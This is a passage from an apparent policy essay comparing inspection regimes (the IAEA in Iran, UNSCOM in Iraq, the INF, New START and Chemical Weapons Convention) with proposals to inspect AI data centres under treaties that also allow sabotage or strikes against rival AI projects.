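The leaks are easy to establish because journalists say they have received the confidential reports. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent member states its latest confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press and Reuters both quoted it that day. Iran has complained about such leaks since at least September 2005, when it asked the agency to bear in mind "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". In December 2020 Reuters cited another confidential document in reporting that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in its underground plant at Natanz. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's envoy to the agency, protested that such reports reached the media before they were declassified, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

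This does not show that IAEA staff leak the reports. Diplomats from many countries receive each report, and any of them could give a copy to a journalist. A leak is also of little use to an attacker, because the American and Israeli governments already have the report and, if the Board follows its usual practice, everyone else can read it within days.

Iran's objection to the content of the reports is therefore more serious than its objection to the leaks. Iran argued in a 2013 note (Iran Watch, 2013) that information from inspections was confidential and that the agency should not have published so many technical details. The 35 governments on the Board do need some of these details, because they cannot judge whether uranium is missing without knowing how much there was and how far Iran had enriched it, but it is less clear that they need to know where the uranium is.

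In November 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution telling Grossi to report on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The United States, a member of the Board, had bombed Iran's enrichment plants five months earlier. If Iran had moved uranium after the attacks and let inspectors verify it, a full report would have revealed its location to the United States. The agency could reduce this danger by confirming the amounts and omitting the locations, but the Board would have to accept a less complete report. Inspectors have not been able to see the uranium since the attacks, so Grossi has had no new locations to report.

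### The finding that preceded the bombing

Iran also says that governments use the agency's findings as a pretext. According to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, complained that certain countries were using IAEA reports to build legal cases against other states. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board that its mandate "must never be weaponized for national agendas". In the same speech (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*), he urged members to vote against the American-backed draft resolution of September 2026, which he said rewarded aggression.

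Much of the suspicion arises because Israel attacked the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel could hardly have prepared a twelve-day bombing campaign overnight, so the finding cannot have prompted it to start planning. It may have waited for the finding to make the attack easier to justify, or the timing may have been a coincidence. The IAEA's documents record what the agency knew, so they cannot show why Israel attacked when it did.

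The finding was a poor legal basis for bombing. It stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, not that Iran was making a weapon. Najafi told the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". That is a fair point against treating the finding as proof of a bomb, but inspectors cannot rule out diversion from a stockpile they cannot check. Under the agency's statute, the consequence of non-compliance is a report to the Security Council, and the Board had put off making one.

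On the day the attack began, Grossi reminded the Board of earlier resolutions by the agency's members, under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. He said that nobody should ever attack such facilities, whatever the circumstances. The agency's summary of his statement does not accuse Israel by name of breaking the law, which helps to explain why Eslami was still demanding a condemnation seventeen months later.

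The agency cannot stop governments from quoting its work. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency estimated that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium in June 2025 for ten nuclear weapons if it enriched the material further. Supporters of an attack and supporters of a deal could both cite that estimate.

### What an attacker could have learned

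A military planner could have learned from the agency's reports the name and general location of every declared facility, how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was. The June 2026 report also says that Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but it does not give floor plans, the depth of the tunnels or the position of equipment. Inspectors know some of these details because they have been inside the plants and studied the designs. This knowledge would be as useful to an air force as UNSCOM's catalogue of missile machinery, and the safeguards agreement forbids the agency to share knowledge of this kind.

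Israel and the United States also had satellites, intercepted communications and informants. They have not published their target folders, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the information in them came from each source.

Diplomats believe Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is in the tunnel network there, which was among the targets in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran later told the IAEA that the plant had been attacked. No inspector had been there, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is. If the attackers aimed at the plant, they must have found it by means other than inspections. But they may have hit the tunnels because of the uranium there, without knowing about the plant.

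The 2026 war offers a similar test. On 27 February, the day before it began, the agency reported new activity around the Isfahan tunnels. It had noticed the vehicles at the entrance in commercial satellite images, which any government can buy, though an Iranian official might well see the report as identifying a target. When the agency later described the damage from the new attacks, it listed buildings at Natanz, a structure at Bushehr and a heavy water plant at Khondab, but did not mention the tunnels.

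### Iran and Iraq compared

Much more is known about the misuse of inspections in Iraq than in Iran:

| Question | UNSCOM in Iraq | The IAEA in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Did a hostile government use inspections to spy? | Yes, American officials confirmed it | Iranian officials allege it and have published no evidence |
| Did confidential information get out? | Yes, governments debriefed the inspectors they had lent | Yes, news agencies quote restricted reports; their sources are not public |
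| Did inspectors' knowledge help to choose targets? | Very likely at the missile plants | Unknown |
| Did a finding come just before an attack? | Yes, and the attackers cited it | Yes, by one day; Iran says such findings serve as a pretext |

Despite this difference, both countries shut inspectors out. Iraq did so in 1998, before newspapers had confirmed any spying. A government that expects an attack has to decide whether to admit inspectors based on what they might reveal, and the IAEA cannot prove that none of its staff has ever passed on a secret. Even if it could, its lawful reports would still reach the United States. UNMOVIC's rule that inspectors should receive intelligence but not supply it would not solve this, because the IAEA is required to report to its Board.

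Bombing can also end inspections without anyone spying. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because Iran was too dangerous, and Najafi cites this to argue that Iran is in the same position. He says that the law of treaties excuses a state from an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform. He also says that Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the law that Pezeshkian signed in July 2025.

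Danger also does not fully explain where Iran lets inspectors go. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, but it still let inspectors in that June. Over the spring it gave them no access to its other undamaged facilities, including a research reactor in Tehran. Bushehr is the easiest site for Iran to open, since the reactor runs on low-enriched Russian uranium and a visit reveals little about Iran's own stocks.

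The uranium is also Iran's best bargaining asset. The United States wants Iran to hand it over, and Iran would weaken its position if, before reaching a deal, it let inspectors establish how much had survived. Inspectors would therefore probably have trouble getting in even if Iran trusted them. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's behaviour "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. They may be right about the technical side, but the United States has bombed these sites and still threatens to do so again.

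### What the IAEA no longer knows about the uranium

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025:

| Material | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Enriched up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 |
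| Enriched up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 |
| Enriched up to 20 per cent | 184.1 |
| Enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| **Total** | **9,874.9** |

The estimate was good because inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the most dangerous category, and the agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. Since then it has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 60 per cent material survived the bombing, but nobody from the IAEA has seen it since.

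Inspectors say they have lost "continuity of knowledge". Regular visits, seals and measurements had let them follow the same containers from one inspection to the next. If they return, they will have to count everything again and compare the result with Iran's account of what the bombs destroyed or buried. By the agency's standard, a little over 40 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one weapon. If a tenth of Iran's stock of it were missing, inspectors would need to know whether it was under the rubble or someone had taken it.

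Since February 2021, inspectors have been unable to visit the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, so even before the bombing the agency did not know how many Iran had. A state with hidden uranium and hidden centrifuges could use the centrifuges to enrich the uranium. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the undiscovered plant at Isfahan and did not know whether it contained nuclear material.

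## How the INF, New START and chemical weapons treaties limit what inspectors learn

Iran cannot ensure that IAEA inspectors keep quiet after they go home. American and Soviet negotiators faced a harder problem in the 1980s, because the inspectors visiting each country would work for its rival and report what they saw. The negotiators therefore relied less on promises than on rules about where inspectors could go, what they could carry and what their hosts could hide from view. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adapted some of these rules for an international inspectorate.

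Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the main precautions in nuclear agreements. Hosts examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival, escort them throughout the visit, keep perimeter monitors out of the plants they watch, cover warheads and stop video cameras from sending live pictures abroad. The first four match the rules of the two American–Russian treaties described below. The fifth does not always apply, since the IAEA receives camera data remotely from some nuclear plants with the host's agreement. Baker also quotes an IAEA report that said no government had ever complained of a leak of inspection data. That statement is out of date, since Iran has made such complaints since at least 2005.

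### The American post outside a Soviet missile factory

The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared espionage. It accepted them in the INF Treaty of December 1987, which required it and the United States to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let American inspectors visit 130 Soviet sites and Soviet inspectors visit 31 American ones.

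Both governments expected spying. According to the official US history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the director of the FBI chose one of the American inspection agency's three deputy directors, who dealt only with counterintelligence. The agency also recruited Russian linguists and former military attachés to Moscow. An attaché's job includes gathering military information, so Soviet officials must have known that some inspectors might spy.

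The treaty forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without permission from the government that had sent them. This protected the host's secrets from newspapers and other countries but not from the rival government that sent the inspectors, so the host relied on limiting what they could see.

The best example is the permanent American post at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, the Americans wanted to be there because the factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons. One of the clearest differences was that the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer.

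The first 24 American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. Up to 30 at a time could live there and watch the plant around the clock for as long as thirteen years. They could patrol the fence but never enter the plant.

When a shipment was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, the Soviets had to say before it reached the gate whether it contained a missile of that size. The Americans could then weigh and measure the vehicle, and had to let it pass if it was too small or too light to hold one. If it carried a missile, they could measure the canister and scan it to find the length and diameter of the stages inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look in, but the missile stayed inside. These checks could show that an SS-25 was not an SS-20 without revealing how the factory built the SS-25 or how its guidance system worked.

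Washington still learned how fast the Soviet Union was producing one of its newest nuclear weapons, because the inspectors recorded every month how many missiles of that size had left the plant. Scott Ritter served at Votkinsk as a young Marine officer and reportedly earned a CIA commendation for his work there. He could have earned it without breaking any rule, since a careful count at the gate was useful intelligence.

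Soviet officials examined the equipment whenever the Americans brought it into the country. If an item could do more than the inspection required, they could impound it until the team left. Equipment stored at the airport was kept under a lock that needed a key from each side. The Soviets also received the inspectors' names in advance and could reject people. Americans living at the post could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure, with permission, and with an escort if the Soviets wanted one.

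The same rules applied in Utah, where Soviet inspectors watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States had no equivalent of the SS-25 problem and opened the plant for reciprocity. American negotiators therefore had to consider whether they would accept Soviet inspectors using in Utah any right they demanded at Votkinsk.

The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START I. Monitoring under that treaty began in January 1995, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Baker reports that New START, signed in 2010, dropped such monitoring posts because they were expensive and not very useful.

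### One inspection under New START

New START limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could have ready for use. Under START I, inspectors only checked that a missile carried no more than the maximum number of warheads assigned to its type. New START required them to confirm the actual number, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. To do this, they had to look at the most secret part of the missile.

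The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice before inspecting a missile base, but the notice did not name the base. Up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport, where escorts met them and took charge of their movements. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lists what the team could bring, including tape measures, two magnetic compasses, two pocket calculators and ten torches. The host examined all of this equipment. Inspectors could bring personal electronics into the country if the host agreed, but could not use them at the base.

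Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The host then had an hour to stop the movement of missiles and other treaty items there, and 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There, escorts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Technicians exposed the missile's front section, leaving a cover over each warhead. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the number the escorts had given them.

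Sometimes one of the shapes was not a warhead, and the host could prove this with a neutron detector. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so a warhead containing it should produce a higher count than the surroundings. An escort first took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If that average is B, the threshold was:

**T = B + 4√B**, rounded up to a whole number

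With a background of 100 counts, the threshold would be 140. The inspectors chose a point on the object, and the escort placed the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from it and took two more readings. If the average of the two readings was no higher than the threshold, the object was accepted as non-nuclear. Random variation would push a harmless object over the threshold only about once in 30,000 tests. The detector was less suited to finding a weapon made only of highly enriched uranium, which emits few neutrons.

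The host used the detector only on objects it said were not warheads, so the inspectors never measured radiation from a real warhead.

| Subject | What inspectors learned | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen missile | Its identification number and how many warheads it carried | The shape and design of the warheads |
| An object declared non-nuclear | Whether its neutron count exceeded the threshold | What the object was for |
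| The silo | Whether it was in roughly the declared place | Its precise coordinates, unless already known |
| The rest of the base | The number of missiles and launchers covered by the treaty | Plans, communications and unrelated equipment |

Inspectors checked a silo's position with the host's satellite navigation receiver. The escort decided where to stand, and a reading counted as correct if it was within twelve seconds of arc of the declared position, about 370 metres north to south. This precision was enough to identify the silo but added little to what satellites could show an attacker.

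Under New START, the host also supplied the camera and took the pictures, from an angle that the inspectors and their escorts agreed on. This was stricter than the INF Treaty, under which escorts took the photographs with the inspectors' own camera. Because a host could tamper with its own equipment, the inspectors tested the host's receivers at two known places, one chosen by each side, then sealed them in a case and checked the seal at the silo.

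The rules for neutron detectors went further. A country had to let the other side buy or examine its model of detector before using it in the other's territory. The host's experts could later take the detectors partly apart at the airport. UNSCOM never examined its American camera relays this way.

New START is no longer in force. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American arms control organisation. In the speech announcing the suspension, Vladimir Putin said that Western specialists had helped Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, and called it absurd that the West now wanted to inspect such bases. Iraq had made the same argument, that a country should not have to show its bases to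 people helping to bomb them. Putin did not show that inspectors had supplied any targets.

Without inspections, the United States became less sure of Russia's numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States did not respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two countries with no legal limits on their long-range nuclear forces.

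### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Long-range missiles are large, and countries do not build them for civilian use. Chemical weapons are harder to inspect for, because an ordinary factory may use some of the same ingredients and equipment, and its owners have commercial secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has more than 190 members, allows a much broader search than the missile treaties. Any member can ask inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours.

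The accused state can instead use managed access, a set of rules that let it hide unrelated secrets. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention, so that the laboratory does not discover a company's recipe. It can let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a particular room.

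In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to a violation. If a cabinet is under a sheet, for example, the state might lift a corner or let inspectors measure it. But no rule in the convention can set in advance how much evidence is enough, so the inspectors and their hosts have to negotiate this during the limited time for the inspection. The state may also wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the perimeter. The state would find it difficult to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a factory in that time, but it could easily remove a box of files from an office.

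Member states can also reject individual inspectors. The OPCW sends them its list of inspectors, and each state has 30 days to object in writing. A state can object later, but it cannot remove someone from a team once it has been notified of that team's inspection. If a state rejects so many people that the OPCW cannot do its work, the director-general takes the matter to the Executive Council. For challenge inspections, the team may not include citizens of the accusing or accused state. Under such a rule, Americans could not have joined an inspection that the United States had requested.

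The right to refuse inspectors protects a state from suspected spies but also lets it exclude good inspectors. Iran has the same right under its agreement with the IAEA. In September 2023 it barred several inspectors who, according to Rafael Grossi, made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for Iran. With this right, Iraq would surely have refused Ritter, because he worked closely with foreign intelligence services and because he understood how Iraq hid things.

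The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules resemble the promises UNSCOM's inspectors made, with some additions. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and it classifies what it receives. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A country receives 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential material about it. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. These measures make careless leaks less likely and give states a place to complain, but they would not necessarily expose an inspector secretly working for an intelligence agency.

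As far as is publicly known, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW has held practice ones. The United States has accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the convention without requesting one against them. Supporters of the system can argue that the threat of a surprise inspection deters cheating, but the lack of requests could equally mean that members are reluctant to make them. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to be innocent. The accused can also request an inspection in return, which discourages frivolous requests but may discourage serious ones too.

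Managed access has therefore never been tested in the hardest case, where a state is determined to hide a weapon from inspectors searching for it. The American government was unwilling to depend on it completely, and in October 1998 Congress passed a law allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right.

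### Why these arrangements were safer for the inspected state

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to inspect each other and could negotiate about the inspections as equals. Iraq accepted UNSCOM after losing a war, and when it tried to change the terms in 1991, it met an implied threat of force. Because Iraq could not inspect American sites in return, American officials could seek more access in Iraq without considering what they would have to show Iraqi inspectors.

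Reciprocity also gave the Soviet Union a way to punish misuse without ending the treaty. If it had caught an American inspector with a forbidden device at Votkinsk, it could have expelled him and demanded tighter rules. Washington would have had a reason to compromise because Soviet inspectors were working in Utah. Iraq could protest mainly by refusing to cooperate, which prolonged the sanctions and risked air strikes.

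Nuclear weapons probably mattered even more. A floor plan of a Soviet missile factory would have been of limited use to American bombers as long as an attack risked nuclear war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat of Soviet retaliation kept an attacker's advantage from inspections small, whereas the United States could bomb Iraq at little risk to itself.

The nuclear powers worried that inspections might help an attacker find their weapons. Baker notes that START I let either side suspend almost the entire verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Iraq also moved things when it feared an attack, but UNSCOM could not let it suspend inspections on those grounds, because Iraq hid its weapons programmes by moving trucks.

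Inspectors under the missile treaties also needed much less access than UNSCOM's did, because they were looking for objects of known size. At Votkinsk they could ignore anything too small to hold an SS-20. UNSCOM was looking for documents and laboratory cultures as well as missiles, and some of its best evidence came from briefcases. Inspectors who have to examine briefcases will inevitably see papers unrelated to weapons.

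The Chemical Weapons Convention has only some of these protections. Its members consented to inspections and can all request them, but many could not retaliate if a powerful member used what inspectors had learned to plan an attack. These members depend much more on managed access and on the OPCW keeping what inspectors learn confidential.

### Whether such rules would have found Iraq's weapons

These treaties depend on the host declaring most of what it has. Under the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors went only to places the two sides had listed, as Baker points out, and each government used satellites and other intelligence to look for hidden missiles elsewhere. The INF inspections did not reveal, for example, that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a banned type, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The transfers became public only in 1990, as communist rule in Eastern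 Europe was collapsing.

The IAEA's record also supports the objection. Baker finds that the agency's standard inspections of declared sites missed secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. New START gave the inspected country 24 hours to bring inspectors to a site. If UNSCOM had given Iraq that long, the convoy of calutrons would have been gone before anyone could photograph it.

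But some of the precautions would have helped Iraq hide weapons far more than others. Advance notice and long delays would have given it time to move equipment, and a right to reject inspectors would have let it exclude the most effective ones. Requiring an independent examination of any sealed electronics supplied by American agencies would not have delayed a single search, and neither would barring inspectors from reporting to their own governments, provided that someone could enforce the ban.

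Letting Iraq examine the equipment, as the Soviet Union did, would have had greater drawbacks. Iraq would have discovered the scanners that UNSCOM used to listen to the guards and probably stopped the operation. UNSCOM would have lost information about how Iraq hid its weapons, and foreign governments would have lost a source on Saddam Hussein's security.

The United States and the Soviet Union never had to make their inspectors search for undeclared weapons. Inspectors counted what the other side had declared, and intelligence agencies looked for the rest without entering the sites. UNSCOM had to search for undeclared weapons itself, using tips and equipment from governments that also wanted to know who was guarding Saddam Hussein.

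## Proposed inspections of AI data centres under the threat of sabotage

UNSCOM's inspectors visited missile plants that the United States and Britain later bombed. Several proposals for controlling AI could recreate that situation, because they would send inspectors into data centres that rival governments might want to sabotage. Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually housed together in large buildings. To confirm that a country is respecting a limit on training, inspectors have to check what its chips are doing, and they may also learn things that would help a rival disable the building or steal the model.

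### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They feared that a state could use a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals who saw such a project coming would want to stop it. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. If every major power knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default.

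To make this threat work, a state needs enough information to find the project, judge how dangerous it is, and ideally disable it without cutting off the businesses and hospitals that use ordinary AI services. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends both espionage and verification to make MAIM more stable. Using inspections to prepare attacks on the Iraqi government fell outside UNSCOM's mandate, but under MAIM a government could regard helping saboteurs as one of the purposes of an inspection.

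Nuclear weapons might not protect the host of an inspection as well as they protected the Soviet Union when it admitted American inspectors. MAIM works only if a government can disable a rival's AI project without starting a nuclear war, and in that case knowledge of the building would again be useful to an attacker. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that governments could count on a rival to show such restraint. It argues that key decision-makers would have to believe in MAIM beforehand, and that there is always someone who has not heard of it. A leader who mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war might retaliate. But the paper also finds that the risk of escalation rises in an unrestrained AI race, so giving up deterrence would not remove the danger.

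### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI, but more about warnings than limits. On 21 September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. American accusations of AI theft were among the reasons for mistrust. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

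The summit led to a regular dialogue that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

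Proposals for inspecting data centres are therefore well ahead of anything the two governments have accepted, which leaves time to fix the proposals' weaknesses.

### Who would inspect, and what they would check

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The agency would begin by testing models and later try out inspections of data centres. Belfield suggests that inspectors at the national level could check whether chips had been tampered with and whether a centre's usage reports were accurate. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join.

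*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regime that borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would combine automatic reports from chips, records of cloud customers, audits of major data centres, and challenge inspections at suspected sites. The convention is an uncertain precedent for challenge inspections because none of its members is known to have requested one.

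The most detailed scheme is a draft treaty of November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

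The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers were using for some leading models in 2025, would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to register the location, type, number and connections of these chips, and would then accept continuous monitoring on site.

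An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. If the Council suspected a secret site, it could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both the host and the country that made the request would approve the inspectors. The Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China, unlike other countries, could each block a challenge inspection on their own territory.

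### What the draft does with inspection results

Under Article X of the draft, the technical body would give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Each government would then reach its own conclusions with help from its intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believe neither country would accept the agreement without this. Full sharing would avoid the problem UNSCOM had with the NSA's partial transcripts, but it is the opposite of UNMOVIC's one-way rule on intelligence.

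Some protections apply earlier. On a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. They may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. Continuous monitoring of chips would produce far more data, and according to a footnote it should use methods narrow enough to exclude military secrets and users' private information.

Developers seeking approval for a larger training run would reveal the most, because they would have to show the technical body all their code and training data under supervision and provide copies of the model on request. Under Article XIII, countries would not gain access to models they did not train without the owner's permission, but Article X forbids the technical body to withhold anything relevant to compliance. Negotiators would have to decide which rule applied if the United States wanted to examine a copy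 of a Chinese model.

The United States and China would be equally exposed to each other, and each could respond to misuse by restricting the other's inspectors. But a country outside the Council would be closer to Iraq's position. Washington and Beijing would both receive information from an Indian or French data centre, while India or France would have no equal right to information from American and Chinese centres.

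Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state if it has credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker must publish its reasons, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change. Under a similar rule in 1998, the United States could have defended bombing missile workshops, but would have struggled to justify hitting a food warehouse in Saddam Hussein's home town.

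The proposal's weak point is that the attacking country judges the evidence itself, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. If the Council's consensus rule applied to that review, the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. Other members would already have promised not to retaliate against a measured and properly targeted action.

Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM and Operation Desert Fox as a precedent for Article XII, alongside the 2025 air strikes on Iran and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. They describe the bombing of Iraq as a result of its failure to comply with inspections, but do not mention there that American agencies had used those inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government and army. They warn that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. The Iraqi case also gives an inspected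 country a reason to distrust an agreement that combines inspections with permission to attack.

### A visit to a centre with 100,000 chips

Suppose that inspectors visit a declared centre with 100,000 H100s, to confirm that it has not trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. They could estimate how long a violation would take:

**Time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved)**

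Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s working at half speed would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The centre has 6,250 times as many chips. At the same efficiency, it would pass the lower limit in under two minutes and the upper limit in under three hours.

Even daily visits could not show that such a centre had obeyed the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The inspectors would have to leave instruments behind and return to check them. UNSCOM did this with its cameras in Iraq, and the relays for those cameras hid the CIA's antennas.

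Intelligence agencies could learn a good deal about the centre without going inside. Scher and colleagues say that centres with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. The H100s alone could draw 70 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each. Wasil, Reed and colleagues explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that infrared images can reveal heat from computing equipment, and that energy use gives a rough estimate of how many operations a centre has performed. But neither method would reliably show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one.

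| Information | Needed to confirm the limit? | Could it aid sabotage or theft? | Do satellites show it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and outer size | Yes | Yes, sabotage | Yes |
| Total energy use | Helpful as a check on declared work | Slightly | Roughly, from heat |
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Slightly | No, though size and heat allow an estimate |
| Speed of connections between chips | Helpful | Slightly | No |
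| Interior layout and supporting equipment | Mostly no | Yes, sabotage | Only what is outdoors |
| Security arrangements and staff | No | Yes, both | Mostly no |
| Records of what the chips computed | Yes, but people need not read them | Yes, theft | No |
| The model, its code and training data | Sometimes, to check the records | Yes, theft | No |

Revealing a data centre's location does the host little harm, because a rival almost certainly knows it already. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The interior is more sensitive, because inspectors who walked through it often enough could learn which equipment would be hardest to replace, as UNSCOM's inspectors did in Iraq's missile plants. Inspectors do not need this information to confirm a limit on computing, so the host could cover equipment and keep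 them to an agreed route, as managed access allows in chemical plants.

Inspectors could check the connections between chips while learning little else about a data centre. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections than running a finished model did. The owner of a centre used only to run permitted models could therefore accept slow connections, and inspectors could verify these without seeing customers' queries.

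A centre that is allowed to train models is harder to check discreetly, because the records that would prove its compliance also contain its trade secrets. Someone who copies a trained model has stolen the finished product, whereas an inspector in Iraq could describe a missile but could hardly carry one out. Inspectors are not the only people who might steal a model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A hostile government that could already steal a model by hacking would gain little from planting a thief on an inspection team, but an inspector's access will become more valuable if companies improve their security.

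### Remote checks and AI inspectors

Much recent research looks for ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed eighteen experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

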